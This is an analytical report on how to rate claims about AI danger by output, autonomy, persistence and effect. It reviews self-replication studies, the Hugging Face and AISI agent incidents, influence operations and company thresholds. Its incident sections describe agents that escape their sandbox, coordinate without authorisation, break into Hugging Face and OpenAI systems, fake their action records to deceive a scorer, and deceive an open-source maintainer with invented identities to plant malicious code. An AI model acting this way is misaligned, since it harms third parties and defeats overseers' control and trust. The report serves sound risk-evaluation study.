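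A test of persistence would have to continue after the break-in, with defenders who look for the intruder and respond to what they find. Testers could then record how long the model kept its access and whether it regained access after the defenders removed it. None of AISI's three cyber ranges works this way, so GPT-6.2 Astra's long runs on the hardest one show only that it could keep access while nobody was trying to remove it.

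A small difference in the defenders' daily chance of success has a large effect over time. If they have probability d of finding and removing an intruder on any given day, the chance that the intruder is still there after t days is

P = (1 − d)^t.

An intruder has a 21% chance of lasting 30 days if d is 5%, and a 74% chance if d is 1%. These values of d are invented, and in practice d would depend on the defenders' skill and the intruder's behaviour. For example, an intruder who copies large amounts of data is easier to notice than one who waits. A model could therefore be very good at reaching a goal quickly but poor at staying hidden afterwards, and testing it on a range with no defenders would not show this weakness.

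Irregular's evasion tests come closer to measuring persistence, but a score for evading detection does not show how many days access would last or what the model would do once defenders noticed it.

Cheap attacks could make a lasting foothold less necessary. An attacker who kept access for an average of 20 days and needed one day to get back in would be inside the network 95% of the time (20 days out of every 21). GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest range cost so little that repeated attacks might be affordable. But competent defenders would close the route the attacker had used, so each return would require a new one. Only a test with defenders who respond could establish whether a model can keep finding new routes faster than people close them.

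The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed does not settle the question either, because how long other teams kept the access would be evidence of their skill more than of Claude's.

### Copying itself and staying running

An agent keeps itself running in the strongest sense if people try to stop it and fail. One way it can do this is by copying itself, because the copy can keep running after the original is switched off. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) defines this self-replication as a running AI system creating another that works in the same way, is separate from the original and keeps running afterwards. People give the initial instruction and may not interfere after that.

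Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of 32 systems copied themselves. This figure counts systems, so it does not give the success rate across attempts. Some of the successful models had as few as 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) and could run on a personal computer. More generally capable systems also tended to be better at copying themselves.

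The finding appeared to contradict OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested some of their own models on similar tasks and concluded that the risk was minimal. Pan and colleagues say they followed the same evaluation protocol. Both conclusions can be true, because the companies were judging risk and Pan and colleagues were reporting a capability. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An agent that has those files and a suitable machine can make a copy without stealing or buying anything. A model that customers reach only through a company's servers would first have to obtain its own parameters, which the company has strong reason to protect.

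Pan and colleagues' definition also requires very little persistence. A copy has to keep running after replication, but it does not have to survive attempts to remove it, and the agent does not have to pay for its computing. Some later descriptions of the result are broader. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) refers to earlier tests of whether agents can acquire resources and replicate, then says that 11 of 32 systems had been confirmed to have "this capability". Pan and colleagues' definition covers replication but not acquiring resources.

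AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tests the parts of self-replication separately. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's parameters, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models AISI tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks. This measure is generous because, if attempts were independent, a model that succeeded only 7% of the time would have an even chance of at least one success in ten.

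The models could rent computing power from cloud providers and copy parameters out of weakly protected systems. They had more trouble passing the identity checks that some services require and setting up agents that would keep running reliably. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. By December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported a success rate of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from 5% in 2023, but said that success in real-world conditions was still unlikely. All of these results predate the models that solved AISI's hardest cyber range, so they are a poor guide to what the best models could do now.

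Even an agent that copies itself reliably may not last. Suppose each running copy makes a new one every 10 days on average, and people find and shut down each copy after an average of 5 days. Each copy then makes an average of half a new copy before it is shut down, so the whole group eventually dies out. If people take 20 days instead, each copy makes an average of two. In a simple model where copying and shutdown happen at random at constant rates, a group that starts with one copy would then have a 50% chance of never dying out.

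Whether agents persist therefore depends on how fast they can set up copies on computers that they have to find and pay for or break into, and how fast people can remove those copies. Pan and colleagues' tests measured neither rate. RepliBench covers many of the skills agents need to set up copies, but the speed of removal depends as much on cloud providers, security teams and the owners of the machines as on the model.

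## What has happened outside tests

Real incidents are the only direct evidence of real-world effect, and they can also show how quickly people find and remove an AI agent. To show that an AI system had an effect, investigators need an outcome, a link between that outcome and the system, and an estimate of what would have happened without the system. Most published cases lack this estimate because nobody can rerun a crime without the AI.

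Real events occasionally come close to showing, by accident, what would have happened without a model's help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked for a plan for a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. If ChatGPT had provided the plan, the campaign would have looked like a result of its help, although the campaign evidently did not depend on that help. But the operators also used other AI models, so the case doesn't show what they could have done without AI.

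Counts of incidents can be too low because much use of AI goes unnoticed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. That count covers only the networks OpenAI caught on its own services. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company.

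Counts of AI-enabled crime can also be too high, because they can include any ordinary crime in which the criminal used a chatbot. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that their targets had already lost to fraud. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages. The report also describes a fake dating service in Indonesia, whose operators seemed to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. These figures came only from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify them. OpenAI thought that targeted advertising was a key driver of the scam.

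Suppose a gang defrauds 240 people a month without AI and 300 with it. A count of AI-enabled fraud would include all 300 victims, although AI accounts for only 60 of them. If there are five identical gangs and investigators find only one, the count is still 300, and AI accounts for 5 × 60 = 300 victims in total. The count matches the true figure only by coincidence, and with other numbers it could be far too high or far too low. A count may also rise only because investigators are getting better at finding cases.

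### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company could not identify the model, but thought it might be a commercial one whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed, or an open-weight one without safeguards. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. The agents were not working for any attacker, although both accounts assumed they were.

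OpenAI found the connection after its monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. The match between two organisations' records is unusually good evidence of a causal link. If a criminal had run an open-weight model at home, there would have been no second set of records to compare.

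The agents were taking the ExploitGym test, where the goal is to get a secret code out of flawed software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and to use only the flaw named in its task. But they could all install software through the same internal server.

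Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

The agents held those discussions on a message board that nobody had given them. An agent stuck on its task found that it could leave messages on the software server, and others replied. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents reached the internet through a flaw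 in the server, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used these with previously unknown flaws to get into the company's systems.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes without attacking anything. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a check for whether the model used the intended flaw, and concluded that the codes would not be enough. OpenAI's version of the test did not run that check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked.

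In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had described the models as looking for test solutions. The August findings also contradict the CSIS account, in which information from Hugging Face helped the models cheat. According to OpenAI, the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained administrator-level access to a group of its servers, copied a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. The agents also used accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked them out, the agents took control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

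The effect of AI is easier to establish in the Hugging Face breach than in a fraud. No person was trying to break into the company through these agents, so the breach would not have happened without them. A test of how much a model helps criminals would not have predicted this real-world effect, because there was no malicious user.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes one agent that called another's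 activity malicious and did not join.

The investigators also think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. An ExploitGym score is meant to measure one agent working alone, so it is a poor guide to what several hundred agents can do when they share results.

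These conclusions rest on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long for a person to read in full. The investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They could not question the research model. Agents had faked some records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and one LessWrong commenter criticised the company for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The investigators write that they marked any removal that mattered to their conclusions. The broad account is credible in part because Hugging Face's own records support some of it, but the explanation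 of the agents' motives depends much more on Sol's reading.

### Mythos 5 and the open-source maintainer

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, AISI found a similar problem in its own tests. It had been comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

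In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files and messages to other people to get them or their AI coding tools to run what it sent. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment.

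AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete the task without going beyond its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive people. AISI discovered the misbehaviour when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. It stopped all the runs within an hour.

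Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must have acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 for Sol (3%). These figures are a weak basis for comparing the models' propensities, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were also not independent, since later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also can't tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and says the evidence so far is mixed.

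| Question | Hugging Face incident | AISI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Working attacks on a live company | Malicious code, fake identities and deceptive messages |
| Autonomy | OpenAI set the tasks; the agents chose the target and organised the attack | AISI set the task and allowed internet access; the agent chose whom to deceive |
| Persistence | About two days inside Hugging Face; OpenAI was still removing access on 20 July | Activity over four days; later agents reused accounts |
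| Real-world effect | A breach, with private data copied and servers rebuilt | Real people targeted; no resulting harm found |

The Hugging Face incident is also some of the best evidence on how long agents can keep access when defenders respond. Hugging Face removed them within days. At OpenAI, an agent running on a different model regained administrator access on 19 July using material that earlier agents had left behind, so the access outlasted the agents that first obtained it. But the agents did not keep themselves running. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that investigators picked out as the main coordinators, probably because something outside the group ended their runs.

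### Influence operations and the Breakout Scale

An influence operation is a covert attempt to sway public opinion or political decisions. Its outcome is harder to observe than a break-in, because few of the people who see a fake post will ever tell a researcher whether it changed their minds. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of such operations, proposed a substitute in 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, rates an operation by how far its material spreads:

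| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

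Researchers can apply the Breakout Scale as soon as they find an influence operation, using evidence that others can check. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents it as an advantage that they do not have to measure changes in the targets' behaviour, but this also means that a high rating does not prove the operation persuaded anyone.

OpenAI uses the scale in its threat reports. The Decoder reported that no operation in an early report went above Category Two. Ratings in 2026 have ranged from Category One to Category Four.

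| Operation | OpenAI's report | Rating | Evidence of an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | February 2026 | Low Four | Facebook posts with fewer than ten reactions; articles in regional news outlets |
| Articles on African politics under an apparently invented academic's name | February 2026 | Low Four | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites |
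| Comments and cartoons against US technology policy | June 2026 | One | Little or no visible engagement |
| Promotion of a supposed research institute in Israel | August 2026 | Low Three | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |

The ratings don't follow audience size. The Argentine campaign is in Category Four because a few news outlets published its articles, even though hardly anyone reacted to its posts. The institute's promoters had far more followers, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) puts them a category lower. Taken literally, the scale would assign Category Six to a call for violence that nobody read. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but works less well for those that don't need a wide audience. For example, a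 campaign to frighten a dozen dissidents could succeed completely and still rate very low.

In all four operations, producing text was much easier than getting people to read it. The users behind the June case asked for comments in bulk. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) found that most of the resulting posts it could identify got little or no response. Instructions for the Argentine campaign required every fake account to post 20 times a day.

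The clearest evidence comes from a Russian operation described in OpenAI's February report. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. Since the same model wrote all the tweets at the same time, OpenAI concludes that follower count probably mattered more than AI authorship. Follower count may not explain the whole difference, because the larger account also got more views per follower, about one view for every four followers compared with one for every fifteen.

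AI may still save these operators money, or let a small team work in languages it doesn't speak. But that lowers their costs, and the number of posts they produce is very weak evidence of their effect on the public. AI contributed little to even the most elaborate of the four operations. The supposed institute's website was full of academic work, but OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

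### Alignment failure or security failure

Even people who accept the same facts about the July incidents disagree about what went wrong. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and attributes it partly to misalignment, meaning the models pursued goals their developers did not intend. It lists four patterns: cheating to get a better score, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and taking on other agents' goals. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training had reinforced some of the cheating. Many AI safety researchers expect such incidents to become more frequent and more damaging as agents become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning.

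Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, call the incidents "primarily a security story". They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and that companies would do more good by spending extra money on limiting what agents can do than on alignment. They also want companies to be liable for their agents' actions. But they do not think that old security methods are enough, and they concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks that arise before a model's release.

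OpenAI's own timeline supports much of the security argument. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same, and the on-call responders advised the staff that they did not need to stop it. After the incident, OpenAI at first blocked all outbound connections from the test environment, which it could have done earlier.

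In early July, after the agents' activity had crashed the software server, OpenAI rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator access. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board and a new way out. Fixing known flaws gives little protection against agents that can find unknown ones, so the argument that such agents can be controlled depends on stricter isolation and on people acting on alerts.

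Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the agents were bad at hiding what they had done, because their behaviour became public before they could do serious harm. But in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents tampered with their records to fool the automated scorer, not people, so the incident shows little about how hard it would be to catch agents that were trying to hide from their developers.

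Isolation would not have fully solved the problem in the AISI incident either. AISI could have restricted internet access, and now plans to, but a company can't do the same to an agent whose job is to send emails or contribute code. Clearer instructions may help, since GPT-6 Astra hardly ever attacked outside projects in AISI's later simulations when its instructions forbade internet access. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been told to use only the flaw named in their task, and they spent days looking for a way around that instruction.

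## Schemes that rate a claim on several dimensions

The Hugging Face breach and a score on a virology test bear on different questions about how dangerous AI models are, but a company or regulator has to weigh them together. Several organisations have published schemes to help with this. Some produce a yes or no, which makes it clear when to act, while others report several ratings separately, which preserves more of the evidence.

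### Company thresholds

A capability threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, but its definition usually combines several of the four questions. OpenAI classifies a model as Critical for cyberattack if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can discover previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human intervention. The second is that the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

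Both conditions combine a demanding output with nearly complete autonomy, and neither includes persistence or requires actual harm. A model needs to meet only one of them, but it has to meet every part of that one. On a strict reading, a model that could break into almost any bank with ten minutes of an expert's help would meet neither condition.

OpenAI's published evidence for Astra fits the flaw-finding condition better. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of the compartment that a hardened browser uses to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran its own commands as soon as the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

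The announcement does not say which condition Astra met. It describes success against two hardened systems, but the condition requires "many". OpenAI's summary also describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is weaker than "without human intervention" because a person could make a few important decisions without guiding each step. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence on both points. The best evidence on whole attacks came three months later, when two Astra models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range.

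OpenAI's conditions treat autonomy as all or nothing, but published scales divide it into levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The attackers in the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed were approvers, because they authorised each major escalation, while AISI's staff were observers in Zero Energy. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) also has a "consultant" level, but there the consultant is the AI. A claim that a system works "at consultant level" could therefore mean that the AI advises a person or that a person advises the AI.

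Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its cyber threshold by uplift. A model reaches it by helping with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Whether the model works alone doesn't matter. A model could be above this threshold and below OpenAI's Critical one, even if the two companies agreed on every test result. Expected harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well defenders would respond, so the rating includes a forecast of real-world effect that can't be obtained from any capability test.

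Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory, requires a model to change both beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, but does not require the changes to last. Testing only beliefs or only behaviour would not be enough, because the AI versions that changed opinions most in the petition experiments were not the ones that won the most signatures. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research is purely about effect, so a test score could not establish that it has been met. It requires that AI "has been used" to speed up AI development and that progress has become substantially faster than in the past.

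Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its biological and chemical thresholds partly by who is using the model. One concerns whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of weapon. Another concerns new weapons and depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist whose skills may be shared by only a few hundred people in the world. The trial of novices by Active Site is relevant to the threshold for known weapons but provides almost no evidence about the one for new weapons. Anthropic also has a threshold that depends on persistence, which covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that "irreversibly" raises the odds of a later catastrophe.

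### Ratings of evidence, models, actors and events

SecureBio ranks evidence about biological risk in four tiers: theoretical arguments, tests of models on a computer, uplift studies in real laboratories, and actual incidents or near-misses. Demonstrations, such as a striking chat transcript, have no tier because SecureBio regards them as a way of presenting evidence. The tiers rate how convincing a kind of evidence is, not how dangerous a model is, so an uplift study is in the third tier even if it finds no uplift. SecureBio also warns that people may conclude "no risk" from a study whose design could not have detected the risk.

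SecureBio guesses that the first people to cause biological harm with AI will already be almost capable of it without AI, so even after an incident, investigators would struggle to prove that AI made the difference. To make the tiers more useful, SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", test scores that predict the results of laboratory studies. If such scores exist, researchers could use a few expensive trials to learn how to interpret many cheap tests.

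Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, rate the model itself, testing 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology. They estimated knowledge from 3,773 multiple-choice questions, only 304 of which concerned specific hazards. To measure refusal, they had an AI attacker pressure the models for five rounds in each of 298 scenarios. They then asked 200 open-ended questions and recorded how often each model withheld an answer and how severe its answers were.

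Jin and colleagues reject a single total because the ratings are in different units and a high number means danger on some and safety on others. A total would also hide differences between models. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge, but scored 89.9 and 60.2 out of 100 for refusal.

The paper does combine two of its figures into an expected harm per question,

E = (1 − r) × h,

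where r is the share of questions on which the model withholds an answer and h is the average severity of the answers it gives. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered everything with an average severity of 69.6, so its E is 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of answers, but the rest averaged 77.1, which gives an E of 69.0. The two look equally harmful, but someone prepared to keep rephrasing a refused request would probably get more out of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All these ratings concern the model's output and how easily a user can get it. Jin and colleagues leave long autonomous work and actual harm out of the framework.

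CSIS rates how far a particular actor is from causing a particular harm. In its metaphor, the actor climbs a ladder of money, materials, skills and access toward a gate, the point at which the harm becomes feasible. The gate's height represents difficulty, not the amount of harm, and AI may add rungs to the ladder. For example, researchers who used a model to design phage genomes made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. Such a model adds a rung for a laboratory that can screen 300 viruses, but not for a novice who cannot build the designs.

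This approach correctly makes a model's danger depend on who is using it, but the ladder has no units, so there is no way to decide whether an actor who lacks one difficult skill is closer to the gate than one who lacks three easy ones.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) rate loss-of-control events by severity and persistence. Persistence here means how hard it is to stop the damage, not how long a result lasts. Malicious code that anyone could delete has low persistence, even if it survives for years because nobody deletes it.

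The taxonomy separates a deviation from bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. Strict loss of control covers only the most severe and permanent events, such as human extinction. The Hugging Face breach was presumably a deviation under this taxonomy, even though the agents acted with a great deal of autonomy.

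### Average, minimum or profile

Suppose an evaluator rates output, autonomy, persistence and effect from 0 to 4. A model that takes over a company's network by itself, is locked out within minutes and causes no harm might get (4, 4, 0, 0). A chatbot that does half the work in a series of moderately successful frauds, whose victims stay deceived for a few weeks, might get (2, 2, 2, 2). Both average 2, but they call for different responses, because the frauds are already hurting people and the network attack is a warning about what could happen next time.

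The average also depends on how the evaluator numbers the levels. The levels are in order, but the step from 0 to 1 isn't necessarily as large as the step from 3 to 4. If the evaluator numbers the same five levels 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, the network attack averages 4 and the frauds average 2. If the evaluator numbers them 0, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the network attack still averages 4 but the frauds average 6, so the ranking reverses even though neither case has changed.

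Taking the minimum avoids this problem, as long as all the dimensions use the same levels. The network attack gets 0 and the frauds get 2, however the evaluator numbers the levels above 0. A minimum makes sense when harm requires every part and nobody can make up for a missing one. OpenAI's Critical rating works roughly this way. It has two conditions, each only as strong as its weakest part, and the model gets credit for the stronger condition.

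But a person can often supply what the model lacks. A model that writes excellent laboratory plans and can do no laboratory work might get 4 for planning and 0 for execution, so its minimum is 0. A virologist with 2 for planning and 4 for execution could use it to reach 4 on both. To allow for this, an evaluator can take the better of the model and the person on each part before taking the minimum:

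R = minimum over all parts of max(model's rating, person's rating).

The virologist's R is 2 alone and 4 with the model. A novice who scores 1 on both parts has an R of 1 with or without the model, because execution still limits them. This expresses CSIS's ladder as a crude formula. It assumes that people can recognise and use the better plan, which many novices in the Active Site trial could not do. It also ignores cases where two mediocre partners achieve something together that neither could alone.

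A minimum is also a poor guide to danger when a low rating comes from the test rather than the model. An attack on a simulated company affects no real people, so its minimum would be 0 however capable the attacker was. A profile that lists all the ratings without combining them avoids both this mistake and the false tie that averaging produces. But a profile doesn't by itself produce a decision, and there may be no way to rank two profiles overall. A company that needs a yes or no can set a rule for profiles in advance, such as "high output, and either high autonomy or a plausible user who could do the rest".

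### Five results rated

The ratings in this table are this report's own. They run from 0 (researchers looked and found no clear sign) to 4 (a very high level). "Not tested" means the result could not have provided the evidence.

| Result | Output | Autonomy | Persistence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site trial | 2: useful advice with serious errors | Not tested: novices did all the lab work | Not tested: a finished sample ended the task | Not tested: harmless materials, nobody outside involved |
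| Zero Energy (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 4: control of the research network in every run | 3: no help during the attack, but AISI set the goal and gave access | Not tested: nobody tried to remove the model | Not tested: the company was simulated |
| Covert persuasion study | 0: arguments caused no clear shift in opinion | 2: the chatbot wrote the arguments, but researchers set its aim | Not tested: the eight weeks were exposure, not follow-up | 0: no clear change in what people thought of the policy |
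| ExploitBench (GPT-6 Astra) | 4: full credit on all 41 flaws | 1: testers supplied the flaw, a description and the patch | Not tested: running its own code ended the task | Not tested: no outside target |
| Hugging Face incident | 4: working attacks on a live company | 4: agents chose the target and organised the attack | 2: about two days inside before removal | 2: private data copied and servers rebuilt |

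Persistence is the column with the least evidence. Only the Hugging Face incident has a persistence rating, because real defenders responded. The most impressive test results, from Zero Energy and ExploitBench, are not rated for persistence or effect.

The trial's main finding, that AI gave novices no clear uplift, does not appear in its row because the four ratings describe only what happened when AI was used. A profile should report uplift separately whenever a study has a comparison group.

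### Weaknesses the schemes share

Careful raters could disagree with several of the ratings above. The covert persuasion study gets 0 for output because its arguments had no clear effect, but someone who read the arguments might give them a 3. It gets 0 for effect on the assumption that studying people who used a chatbot for eight weeks is close enough to testing it in the outside world, but a stricter rater would write "not tested".

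FUSE is the only one of these schemes to report how well its raters agree. Three experts scored 50 conversations for refusal and 50 answers for harm, and their agreement was 0.91 for refusal and 0.85 for harm, where 1 is perfect. But an AI judge did most of the scoring, and it rated the models' refusals 23.8 points stronger and their answers 18.4 points more harmful than the experts did.

Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models, which it does reasonably well. A threshold also requires the scores themselves to be accurate. On the conversations that both the judge and the experts scored, the average for refusal was 82.5 from the judge and about 59 from the experts, so a pass mark of 70 would give opposite results depending on who did the scoring.

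Company thresholds have a similar problem, because even a numerical definition can be read in more than one way. In April 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for AI research after readers noticed that "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two normal years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. If automation doubled only the rate at which algorithms improve, they would become nine times as efficient while computing power still tripled, for a 27-fold improvement, or one and a half normal years of progress.

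Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes some judgement even when the wording is clear. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two thresholds that have been revised since the previous report. A model that crosses a revised threshold may be no more capable than one that stayed below the earlier version.

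The way an evaluator handles missing ratings can reverse a ranking. If the evaluator averages only the available ratings, Zero Energy gets 3.5 and the Hugging Face incident gets 3, so the simulated attack outranks the real one. Counting blanks as zeros lowers Zero Energy to 1.75, as if someone had shown that the model could neither keep its access nor harm a real company. The available evidence supports only a range, from 1.75 if both missing ratings are 0 to 3.75 if both are 4.

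FUSE shows the same effect with real data. Claude Opus 4.8 withheld 18% of answers to the harm questions: 1% were refusals in words, and 17% were empty replies, probably because a filter outside the model had removed them. If empty replies count as safe, the model's expected harm is 63.9, lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 69.6. If they count as answers of average severity, it is 77.2, which is higher. Jin and colleagues report both figures. The lower one describes what customers receive, and the higher one is a better guide to what they might get if the filter failed.

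When OpenAI first assessed Astra, it treated an unknown as the worst case. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level, and OpenAI tightened its controls before it had finished testing. This approach is sensible for a short time, but if evaluators applied it to every untested cell, nearly every strong model would get the top rating for persistence and effect, and the ratings would no longer distinguish between them.

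Dimensions that depend on each other cause double counting. In FUSE, the refusal score from the conversations and the share of withheld answers correlate at 0.87, partly because empty replies count as safe in both. An average that included both would count refusal twice. Knowledge, refusal and severity correlate less strongly, at 0.33 to 0.56, but with only 12 models these estimates are very uncertain. The table above has the same problem, because one small shift in opinion determined two of the persuasion study's ratings.

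The loss-of-control taxonomy has an extreme version of the problem. Stix and colleagues found 40 relevant scenarios in 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough to plot. They used economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, and gave each scenario the same value on both axes. Severity and persistence are distinct, since a power cut may do enormous damage and end within a day, but every point on the graph lies on the diagonal, so it cannot show whether severe events are also hard to stop in practice.

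The people who choose the ratings may also benefit from low ones. Crossing a threshold can delay a product or require expensive safeguards, and the company that set the threshold usually also decides whether its model has reached it. SecureBio points out that a developer could suppress a model's performance on a dangerous-capability test while the model's underlying ability kept growing. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review of that framework, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Companies do not always act on this incentive. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and the rating led to delays and restrictions.

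A company can get a low rating without falsifying anything. It can test with weak prompts and few tools, or leave a dimension untested and let readers take the blank for a zero. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies whose policies have provisions on accountability, but only 7 whose policies cover elicitation. Without a rule on how hard testers must try, a low score may reflect a lack of effort. A company can also add a filter that returns empty replies, which improves a model's refusal score in FUSE but leaves the model's knowledge unchanged.

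## How often claims go beyond their evidence

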